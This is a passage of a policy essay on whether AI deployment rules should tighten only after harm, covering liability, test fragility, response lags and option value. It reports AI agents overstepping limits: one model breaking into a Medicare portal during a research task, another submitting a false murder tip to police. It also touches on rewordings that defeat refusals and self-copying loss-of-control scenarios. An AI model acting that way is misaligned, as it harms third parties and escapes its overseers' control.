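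By July 2026 there had been a serious incident, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed within days. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. By most accounts, he says, the system did what people had directed it to do and found security flaws along the way. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to stop an intrusion in progress.

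Thierer also expects side effects. Companies may treat the legal standard as "a sort of false baseline of safety" instead of competing to be safer. American law doesn't govern Chinese developers, so it may handicap only American ones. And a government could abuse the power to shut down a communications technology. His main example of how caution can do harm is the commercial drone. While American regulators demanded years of approvals, China took a more permissive approach and came to dominate the market. Drones carry blood to remote villages in Africa, but Thierer says American law forbids such deliveries in the United States.

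The drone example shows that delaying deployment can hurt people too, in this case patients who need blood. But drones are also well suited to waiting for harm before tightening the rules, because when one crashes, people can usually see what happened and whose drone it was, and the damage stays local. It is much less clear that the same approach would work for a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

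The false-baseline objection also applies to harm triggers, because the provider of the agent service could treat any loss up to $10,000 as permitted. The Kill Switch Act is less pre-emptive than Thierer suggests, since its emergency orders can be issued only after an incident. Its pre-emptive part is mainly the duty to keep a working switch.

R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* shows that R Street had joined the coalition against the bill. In 2024 the coalition objected that there were no real cases of mass-casualty misuse, and in 2026 Thierer objected to legislating after one breach. Both positions can be reasonable, since a single event may be a poor guide and nobody died in the breach. But they leave open how much evidence would be enough. Anyone who writes a harm trigger in advance has to answer that question, so a trigger is easier to defend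 than waiting with no rule.

### What tests before release can predict

The second argument is about where evidence comes from. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's safety score depends on the wording of the test. They took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a standard set of 5,694, and wrote each in 20 ways that kept its meaning but changed the formatting or the surrounding instructions. They gave every version to 11 language models, and another model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal.

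The score varied between wordings by at least 5% for most of the models, and by as much as 20% for Mixtral 8x7B. Changing a few characters, for instance from lower to upper case, could turn a refusal into instructions for suicide or drug smuggling.

Stanovsky and colleagues compare testing language models with crash-testing cars. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a good score on one set of questions is little guarantee of a good score on another.

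The experiment supports a narrower claim than Stanovsky and colleagues' conclusion that benchmark performance doesn't indicate how a model will behave after release. They compared one version of a test with another and didn't study any model in real use. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the AI judge may have added some variation. Still, a score that changes when the tester rewrites the instructions is unlikely to predict well how the model performs with millions of users.

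In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reach a similar view from the regulator's side. Some risks may appear only after release, for instance when another company adapts a general model for its own product and unintentionally weakens the safety features. Without a standard way to track what happens next, regulators face what the researchers, borrowing a phrase, call a "data vacuum", and can't easily tell speculative worries from real harms.

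If laboratory tests can't predict how the agent service will fail, they can't predict that its first failure will be mild. This is a problem even if a legislator reasonably argues that the service should go on sale because no laboratory can show how it will fail. Stanovsky and colleagues don't recommend waiting for harm. They want a human involved in every decision and audits of what the system actually does for high-risk uses, and warnings for lower-risk ones. If agent payments counted as high-risk, a person would have to approve each one from the first day.

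Bad tests also weaken some early rules more than others. They are a problem for a staged rule because a pass gives little assurance. They are a weaker objection to a capability trigger because a failure is more informative. If the agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, the testers know it can do so, even if it behaves differently when the test is reworded. The trigger will still miss dangers that the tests fail to reveal.

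Releasing an AI system also doesn't produce evidence unless someone collects it, and companies' own monitoring had detected few of the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues examined. As an alternative to waiting for a lawsuit or a catastrophe, Gailmard and colleagues propose a reporting system for harmful events and near misses. At first, reports would be mandatory only for a narrow set of very serious events and voluntary for the rest, so that companies don't overwhelm the regulator with poor data.

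The need for evidence justifies some deployment, but it also doesn't show that the provider should open the service to everyone at once. Fifty businesses using the agent might reveal most of its common faults, although a rare fault might appear only among 50,000.

### Liability as a reason for care

The third argument is that early limits are less necessary when a company expects to pay for the harm it causes, because it then has a reason to prevent that harm without a regulator telling it how. Courts can also deal with failures that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Kaminski notes that the kind of risk regulation governments usually apply to AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide.

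Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability should be the main control on the risks behind typical accident claims, and that regulation should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

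An earlier mathematical model by Shavell shows how the second and third factors weaken liability. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society does best if the company minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a company with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)* instead, because it pays only if sued and can't pay more than it owns.

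Suppose a developer has $20 billion, could cause an accident costing $200 billion, and has a 50% chance of escaping a lawsuit. It will take as much care as if the accident would cost $10 billion, a twentieth of the actual cost.

The four factors give different results for a frontier developer and for a small deployer (a business that uses someone else's model). One example of a small deployer is a bookkeeping firm with six employees that uses the agent to pay its clients' bills.

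A frontier developer usually knows more about its models than a regulator does. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Anthropic raised $4 billion from Amazon alone. This knowledge gap favours liability, which leaves decisions about care to the better-informed party. The bookkeeping firm, however, knows only part of the risk. It knows how large its clients' bills are, but not how often forged invoices fool the agent at other businesses, which a regulator could learn by collecting incident reports. Shavell extended his model to this kind of divided knowledge and found that companies take even less care if they underestimate the part they can't see.

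Neither a frontier developer nor the bookkeeping firm could pay for all the harm it might cause. The developer could cover the wholesaler's $200,000 many times over, but probably not the damage from a pandemic or a long power grid failure. The bookkeeping firm would run out of money much sooner. If it has $300,000 and the agent sends $1.2 million of a client's money to forgers, the client or an insurer must bear at least $900,000. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring insurance.

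The firm would struggle to escape a lawsuit, since the client knows who handled the payment. The developer could escape one more easily. If one flaw costs 400 businesses $9,000 each, many will decide that suing isn't worth it, and a person in a mental health crisis may be unable to prove that a chatbot caused it. Shavell noted the same problem with health and environmental risks, where harm may be widely spread or hard to trace. When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can also argue that only the criminal is to blame.

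Among opponents of early rules, Lofgren objected to holding the original developer liable for misuse by others, and the coalition wanted the law to hold "bad actors directly responsible." But someone who kills thousands of people with a weapon could never compensate the victims and may not fear a lawsuit. Anyone who says that liability makes early limits unnecessary for this kind of harm therefore has to accept that the developer may have to pay.

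The two cases also differ in administrative cost. If tens of thousands of small firms used the agent, inspecting them all would probably cost more than handling the occasional lawsuit. There are only a few frontier developers, so supervising them would cost little compared with the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

Liability looks like a reasonable main control for the bookkeeping firm, especially with compulsory insurance, and for the ordinary losses a frontier developer causes. It is a poor main control for catastrophes, because the developer could not pay for all the damage and might not be sued.

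A legislature can also combine liability with safety regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found this generally better than relying on either alone. In his model, the regulator can often set a lower safety standard when companies are also liable, because liability leads companies that pose greater risks to do more than the standard requires. This is perhaps the best theoretical case for light limits at the start, but it depends on liability working reasonably well. If companies have too few assets to cover the harm they cause, or are too unlikely to be sued, the best standard is as strict as it would be without liability.

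A harm trigger also gives the provider of the agent service an incentive to prevent harm, because it loses revenue if it loses the payment feature, even if no victim sues. Like liability, this threat works only if somebody detects the harm and traces it to the agent.

### Can a high bar of proof keep the proof from arriving?

All three arguments rest on the idea that lawmakers should have good evidence before they restrict a technology. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers defended a version of this idea, which they called science- and evidence-based AI policy. They argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt rules that require a heavy commitment.

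Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can stop people from gathering the evidence. Companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the faults but never published a report on what had caused them, so outside researchers couldn't learn much from the episode. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's worried email can help the other side in court. Liability can therefore make a company both more careful and less willing to keep records.

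Casper and colleagues also question the motives behind some calls for proof. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such calls to delay regulation, and five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had business ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to examine the article's claims closely, but they don't show that the claims are wrong. The two camps also agree on some things. Lofgren supported SB 1047's whistleblower protection, which is one of the fifteen measures that Casper and colleagues recommend.

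Their conclusion about limits on deployment is fairly cautious. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate but not decisive reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is also a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information. Their fifteen measures include registering frontier models, assessing risks independently, monitoring models after release and reporting incidents. By their assessment, the United States had fully adopted only one of these as of February 2025, a government AI institute.

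In the agent example, keeping logs and reporting losses are process duties, while disabling payments and capping the service at 1,000 businesses are substantive limits. Defenders of waiting could therefore accept all fifteen measures and still leave the payment feature unrestricted until it hurt someone. They also have good reason to support most of the measures, since a rule triggered by harm depends on harm being reported.

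The same distinction applies to SB 1047. Its testing requirement would have produced some of the evidence that Lofgren found missing, so the lack of evidence was a weak reason to reject that requirement. It was a better reason to hesitate over making developers act on the test results, since nobody agreed on how to interpret them.

The argument can still lead to limits on deployment, but less directly. Disclosure may reveal a danger serious enough to justify a limit before anyone is hurt. Some limits also produce evidence. For example, releasing an agent to only fifty businesses restricts the provider, but it lets people watch the agent at work while few customers depend on it.

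Casper and colleagues are less convincing on cost. They call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" and point out that large developers have already promised some of the more demanding measures, such as risk assessments, but they don't estimate the total cost of all fifteen duties. Frontier developers could probably afford it, but similar paperwork would be harder to justify for every bookkeeping firm that uses an agent.

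### When the case for waiting holds

Waiting is easiest to defend when the likely harms are small, visible, attributable, compensable and reversible. If harms are small, people may lose less while everyone learns than they would under strict limits from the first day. The total harm before the limits change has to be small, not just each loss. Otherwise the case of the 400 overcharged businesses would qualify however many more were overcharged. If nobody can see the harm, regulators learn little from deployment. If nobody can attribute it, courts and harm triggers are of little use. Compensation requires an injurer with enough money and a loss that money can make good. Reversibility matters because later limits can't undo the first harm.

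The wholesaler's forged invoice meets these conditions fairly well. The loss is modest, the agent's actions are in the logs, and the provider can repay the money. An agent that emails customer records to strangers is a worse case, even if the mistake is just as easy to trace, because the harm can't be undone. A model that helps someone release a pathogen could meet only the visibility condition, and perhaps only in part, since doctors might notice the outbreak long before anyone suspected a model.

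A drafter has to make these judgements before release, when there is least evidence. Deciding to wait requires a forecast that the first harms will be tolerable. Critics are right that early rules also rest on a forecast, in their case of danger. For invoice payments, banks and insurers have long experience of fraud against human clerks, so the likely losses can be roughly estimated. There is no comparable record for help with a new pathogen.

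## How much harm happens before the limits tighten?

The harm done before the limits tighten depends on how long the response takes, how often new incidents occur in the meantime, and how bad the worst one is. Real cases give some idea of the response time. For the frequency and severity of incidents, simple formulas show how the quantities are related, but nobody has good data on AI to put into them.

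### Four delays

The response lag is the time it takes to detect the harm, attribute it to the AI system, decide what to do, and put the decision into effect. In the agent example, the wholesaler might notice on 24 March that $200,000 is missing, three weeks after the agent paid the forged invoice. The regulator takes another 57 days to confirm that the agent was the cause. It spends no time choosing a response, because the rule already sets the next step. The provider then needs 12 days to switch payments off.

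In two incidents from 2026, most of the delay in telling the victim came before anyone had detected the problem. On 18 June, OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the model tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

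OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days later. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the team found it during a review of past activity that the company began after the July attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. It said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked that inbox once a day. They saw the message the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal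 offline that evening.

Taking the portal offline protected Medicare's data but put no limit on OpenAI's agents. The agent had not broken any current law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory reporting. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these plans as a response to the breach. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the review behind them set no reporting rule or start date. The government expects to legislate in 2027. If a law took effect on 1 January, the earliest date in that year, it would come 197 days after the breach.

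The other incident involved Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages in an automated test. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

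Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had known nothing about it until then, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. They found it in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic told them it had stopped the automated tests immediately and added a new check for future ones, as PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) reports. (PhillyVoice dates the tip to 28 July, which would shorten the detection delay by ten days.)

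| Delay | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Up to 55 days | 72 days |
| Attributing and telling the victim | 29 days, plus 5 for the agency to confirm | 9 days |
| Deciding | 56 days for the government to accept a plan for new rules | Almost none, since the company acted on its own |
| Taking effect | Legislation planned for 2027 | Immediate |

These dates may overstate the lag for more serious harm. Nobody was hurt or lost money in either case, so the victims had little reason to look for a problem, whereas a wholesaler will usually notice a missing $200,000. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". Neither incident would count as a harm under the rule for the agent service.

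The dates may be too optimistic for other harms. If the agent copies a business's customer records to a stranger, the business may be as unaware as the Philadelphia police were. Both companies also found the incidents in their own records and chose to report them, but a company that doesn't check its records might never find any.

### Incidents during the lag

While a regulator works through these delays, the service usually keeps growing. Suppose incidents arrive at a rate of *r* a month when the first harm occurs. If they are proportional to use, and use grows at a continuous rate *g*, the rate after *t* months is *r* × e^(*gt*). Adding up this rate over a lag of *L* months gives the expected number of further incidents:

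*N* = *r*(e^(*gL*) − 1) / *g*

In one example, incidents start at two a month, use doubles every four months, and the lag is six months. The growth rate *g* is then ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 0.173 a month. Use grows by a factor of 2.83 during the lag, and the formula gives about 21 incidents, compared with 12 if use stayed constant.

| Lag | Incidents with constant use | Incidents if use doubles every four months |
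|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 8 |
| 6 months | 12 | 21 |
| 12 months | 24 | 81 |

With growth, each extra month of lag adds more incidents than the one before. Cutting the lag from six months to three prevents 13 of the 21 incidents, while extending it to a year nearly quadruples the total.

The expected harm is the number of incidents multiplied by the average loss. If each incident cost as much as the wholesaler's forged invoice, customers would lose another $4.2 million during the six months, compared with $2.4 million if use stayed constant. By then the regulator would probably have two more harms to confirm, so the later tightening steps could quickly follow the first.

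All these inputs are invented, and the real rate of incidents could rise or fall. Forgers who discover that the agent skips a check will send it more invoices. But customers who hear about the first loss may start checking payments themselves, and no service can keep doubling its users for long.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, a regulator learned at once that the Boeing 737 MAX had crashed and soon had a probable cause, but let the aircraft stay in use until it killed more people. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

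Eight days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. By then the agency had decided that the permanent fix was a design change, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its 30-year life, assuming it grew to 4,800 aircraft. They also assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly if the software misfired. The committee considered that assumption far too optimistic. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, a delay that would have led to the loss of a real aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

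An FAA review board saw the estimate on 11 December. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying.

That decision may have looked less reckless at the time than the total of 15 crashes suggests. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to about one per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. At that rate, a fleet of fewer than 400 aircraft would have roughly a 2% chance of another crash in the seven months before the fix. This crude calculation assumes a constant risk and a full 30 years of service for every aircraft. It also relies on the FAA's assumption about how many pilots would fail to react in time, and the chance was higher if more of them would have failed.

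Meanwhile the number of aircraft at risk was rising, as in the growth formula. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. At that pace the fleet would double in six or seven months. The FAA did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. In February its officials told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off."

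On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA said the next day that it had no data to justify action. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain and several other countries had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The response lag, measured from the first crash, was 135 days, and this second crash happened three days before it ended.

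The FAA has defended waiting to ground the 737 MAX. Its administrator told the committee that after the first crash the agency "really didn't know" the root cause, but his later written answers confirmed that it had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* describes a government review that found the FAA delayed the grounding after the second crash to get and interpret more detailed data, and had not overridden internal recommendations. That finding covers only the three days between the second crash and the grounding. The 157 people on the Ethiopian aircraft died because the MAX was still flying five months after the first crash.

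A harm trigger written in advance might have saved the people killed in the second 737 MAX crash, depending on its standard of proof. If the rule had grounded an aircraft type as soon as a design fault was more likely than not a cause of a fatal crash, the FAA could have acted in November 2018 on what it already knew about MCAS. If the rule had required the final accident report, the MAX would still have been in service in March 2019, because investigators took a year to finish their analysis of the Lion Air crash.

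### When the first qualifying harm is a catastrophe

An airliner crash can kill only the people on board and those near the crash site. Some AI harms have no comparable limit, since one flaw can affect every customer of a service at the same time. A rule that tightens only after harm offers little protection if the first event large enough to trigger it is already a catastrophe.

How likely that is depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. Statisticians often describe very uneven losses with a Pareto distribution, in which every tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. If *t* is the size of loss that sets off the trigger and *c* is the size of a catastrophe, the chance that a qualifying event is also a catastrophe is:

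(*t* / *c*)^*a*

The exponent *a* measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, so a lower *a* means that a larger share of the qualifying events are enormous. In the table, a catastrophe is any loss above $10 billion. The table compares a trigger at $100 million, the figure in the AI Kill Switch Act, with one at $1 billion, the figure for property damage in SB 53.

| Exponent *a* | Trigger at $100 million | Trigger at $1 billion |
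|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 32% |

These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has enough data to estimate *a* for AI incidents. If *a* were 1 and nothing changed after each event, a $100 million trigger would go off an average of 99 times before the first catastrophe, and a $1 billion trigger would go off nine times. Raising the threshold doesn't in itself make a catastrophe more likely, but it removes most of the chances to tighten the limits before one happens.

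The middle row uses a 2010 estimate by Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette that the number of identities lost in a data breach follows a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 0.7. The estimate is only a loose guide here because it measures stolen identities rather than money, and none of the breaches involved AI agents. Other researchers have found that a log-normal curve, which gives extreme events a lower probability, also fits breach data well.

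A low exponent also makes the simple estimate of expected harm unreliable. When *a* is 1 or less, a Pareto distribution has no finite average, because rare, huge losses outweigh all the others. Real losses are limited, if only by the amount of money available to lose, so their average is finite. But the average of the losses seen so far will usually be too low, because the few events that dominate the total probably haven't happened yet.

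If each of the 21 incidents expected at the agent service during a six-month lag costs more than $10,000, the chance that at least one exceeds $10 million is about 2% with an exponent of 1 and about 49% with an exponent of 0.5. The $250,000 cap on single payments would rule out some of these losses, but not those from a flaw that made thousands of payments or leaked customers' files.

The calculation also assumes that the next incident comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which is doubtful while AI systems are becoming more capable. If greater capability made every loss ten times larger, then with an exponent of 1 there would be ten times as many losses above $100 million and ten times as many above $10 billion, so the 1% in the table would stay the same. If greater capability instead made extreme losses relatively more common, and the exponent fell from 1 to 0.5, the 1%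 would become 10%.

New capabilities can also create kinds of harm that don't appear in the old data. If an agent can only read files, monitoring it for longer won't produce any data on payment losses.

According to Head Topics, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone detecting a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, losses from the earlier period occurred when defenders usually had time to repair a weakness before anyone used it, and when a response lag of several months was much less dangerous.

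### What a clean record shows

If a provider says its service has run for months without hurting anyone, how reassuring that is depends on how many times the service has been used. If each use causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 3/*n*, this is close to e^(−3), or about 5%. A record of *n* uses without harm therefore lets people say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, but not that it is zero.

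If the agent has made 10,000 payments without a confirmed harm, its rate of harm could still be as high as three in 10,000. If the provider then opens the service to everyone and the agent makes a million payments a month, that rate would mean 300 harms a month. The approximation is rougher for short records. For the nine missions that the Challenger orbiter completed before it exploded, it gives an upper limit of 33%, compared with an exact limit of 28%.

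The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm that occurred. If people notice only one harm in five, the bound rises to 15/*n*. Between 18 July and 28 September, Anthropic could have believed that its automated tests had never sent a false tip to the police, although one was in a spam folder in Philadelphia.

A clean record is almost useless for estimating the risk of catastrophe. Showing with the same confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without one, under unchanging conditions. If a developer replaces a model after a year, that model can contribute only one year to the record.

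## Does waiting close off later choices?

A harm trigger is useful only if the stricter limits still work when they take effect. The agent service's provider can switch off payments for every customer in an afternoon, because every payment runs through its servers. If each customer ran a copy of the agent on its own computers, payments would continue even if the regulator ordered them stopped.

Tightening the rules after harm can come too late. By then, strangers may hold copies of the system that nobody can take back, people may depend on it, those who profit from it may block limits, or the harm may be impossible to repair.

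### How tightening can come too late

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA. About a week later somebody posted the model's weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't delete those people had already downloaded. Meta and many other developers have since published weights deliberately, and they can't delete downloaded copies of those either.

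After a model is published, a government can still order websites to stop hosting it and forbid companies to use it, and most businesses would obey. These orders would prevent many of the losses from a flaw that hurts honest users, such as a tendency to pay forged invoices. They would do little to stop a criminal who already has a copy and can retrain it to remove its safety features. Kolt, a legal scholar, lists this kind of spread and misuse among the gaps in American and European proposals for regulating AI. A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have the same weakness, because a developer can stop only the copies it controls.

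Dependence on an AI system can make it hard to withdraw, though not always impossible. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. In a milder case, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested, including some who regarded the old model as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Their dependence delayed the model's final removal from ChatGPT by about six months, to February 2026.

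A business or a government office may find it harder to stop using the agent. If the wholesaler has let its accounts clerks go, it can't pay its suppliers the morning after the agent loses its power to make payments. If a benefits office uses the agent, switching it off could leave families without money, and a regulator would have to weigh that harm against the harm of leaving it on. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 is further evidence of dependence.

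People can also become locked into a design. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research on nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons steered the industry away from designs that might have been safer and more efficient. He worries that by the time AI harms appear, developers may be so committed to one kind of system that no safer alternative is ready. Funding several kinds early would give regulators more options.

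David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the wider problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

Leaded petrol shows how resistance makes a late change harder. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the following year several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning. Sales stopped briefly in 1925 but resumed after a government inquiry. When the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in 1973, the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued. The agency won in 1976, but the final ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect only in 1996. Millions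 of drivers owned engines designed for leaded fuel, so they also had reason to want a slow transition.

AI companies and their investors have also begun spending on politics. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The state still enacted a version of the bill, so such resistance doesn't always succeed, but it may grow stronger as more jobs and pension savings depend on AI.

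Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that AI makes the dilemma worse. Earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from the main breakthroughs to widespread use, whereas AI capabilities advance within months. Lawmakers may therefore have little time between learning what a system does and finding it too entrenched to change.

The last possibility is that a regulator can easily tighten the rule, but the damage is permanent. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared about twenty years earlier returned and spread around the world. Its genes had changed so little that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Stricter laboratory rules in 1978 could not have recalled the virus, and its descendants circulated until 2009. Stricter AI deployment rules would likewise be unable to recall a pathogen that somebody made with help from an AI model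 once it had spread.

A lasting loss of control would be worse for a harm trigger, because it would also remove the means of tightening the rules. If a system copied itself to computers that its developer could not find, and kept making new copies whenever people deleted one, the regulator would have nobody to send an order to. No known incident has gone that far. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues from the precautionary principle that international law already obliges states to act against such dangers without waiting for scientific certainty, though the principle's legal meaning is still in dispute. The paper also notes that most experts who warn of human extinction call the probability unclear, not high.

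### The value of keeping a choice open

Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Economists ask the narrower question of when waiting has option value.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) answered this question for land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a government can build on a wilderness now or leave it alone, and nobody knows how much people will value the wilderness later. If the government waits, it can still build if it learns that the loss would be small, but once it builds, it can't use what it learns afterwards. Preservation is therefore worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, even to a government that doesn't mind risk.

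Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result the same year. Using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, he showed that planners who plan as if the average outcome were certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

Economists call Arrow and Fisher's extra value quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes it from the value of being able to postpone a decision, a measure developed for business investment. Both depend on learning, and the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

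### A two-period example

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that a provider can release either widely or to a limited group. In the first period, wide release gives society a benefit of 10 and limited release a benefit of 4. By the second period, everyone knows whether the system is safe. It has a 0.8 chance of being safe, in which case wide use gives a benefit of 10, and a 0.2 chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 100 unless somebody withdraws it.

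After a limited release, withdrawal always works. After a wide release, it fails with probability *q*, for any of the reasons above. The expected values are:

Wide release: 10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × *q* × 100) = 18 − 20*q*

Limited release: 4 + (0.8 × 10) = 12

Wide release is better only if *q* is below 0.3. It is worth 18 if withdrawal always works, far more than the alternative, but its value falls to −2 if withdrawal never works, and society would have been better off without the system.

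The second-period benefit of a safe system makes no difference to the comparison, because society gets it either way. The critical value of *q* is simply what wide release gains in the first period, here 6, divided by the chance of a harmful system times its cost. Changing the last two numbers changes the answer a lot:

| Chance that the system is harmful | Cost if nobody can withdraw it | Wide release is better if *q* is below |
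|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 100 | Any value |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.06 |

To see what learning adds, suppose nobody will know any more in the second period than in the first, and the only choices then are to open the system to everyone or to close it. Opening it would be worth −12 on average, so the provider should try to close it. Limited release is then worth 4 and wide release is worth 10 − 12*q*, so wide release is better whenever *q* is below 0.5.

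With learning, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Learning adds 8 to the value of limited release but only 8 × (1 − *q*) to the value of wide release, because people can act on what they learn after a wide release only if withdrawal works. If *q* is 0.4, a planner who ignores the prospect of learning will make the mistake Henry described and choose wide release when limited release is better.

For the agent service, *q* may be low in the first months, while the provider runs every copy and customers still have staff who can pay bills. It will probably rise as customers dismiss those staff. If the provider publishes the agent's weights, *q* for deliberate misuse is close to 1 from the first day. A provider can keep *q* lower by designing the release to be reversible.

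The example makes several generous assumptions. It assumes that everyone knows the probabilities and losses, although *q* is especially hard to estimate before anybody has tried to withdraw the system. It also assumes that the system does no harm in the first period, so it leaves out any harm during the response lag. In the example, withdrawal prevents either all of the loss or none of it, and a single decision-maker counts all gains and losses equally, whereas a real provider keeps much of the revenue and bears only part of the harm.

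The most important assumption is that limited release reveals a harmful system as reliably as wide release does. If a small group of users would expose the harm only 80% of the time, the provider would sometimes open a harmful system to everyone by mistake. That would reduce the value of limited release by 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4, from 12 to 8, and wide release would be better for any *q* below 0.5. The two best-known economic models of this problem give different results largely because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

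### Learning by waiting and learning by using

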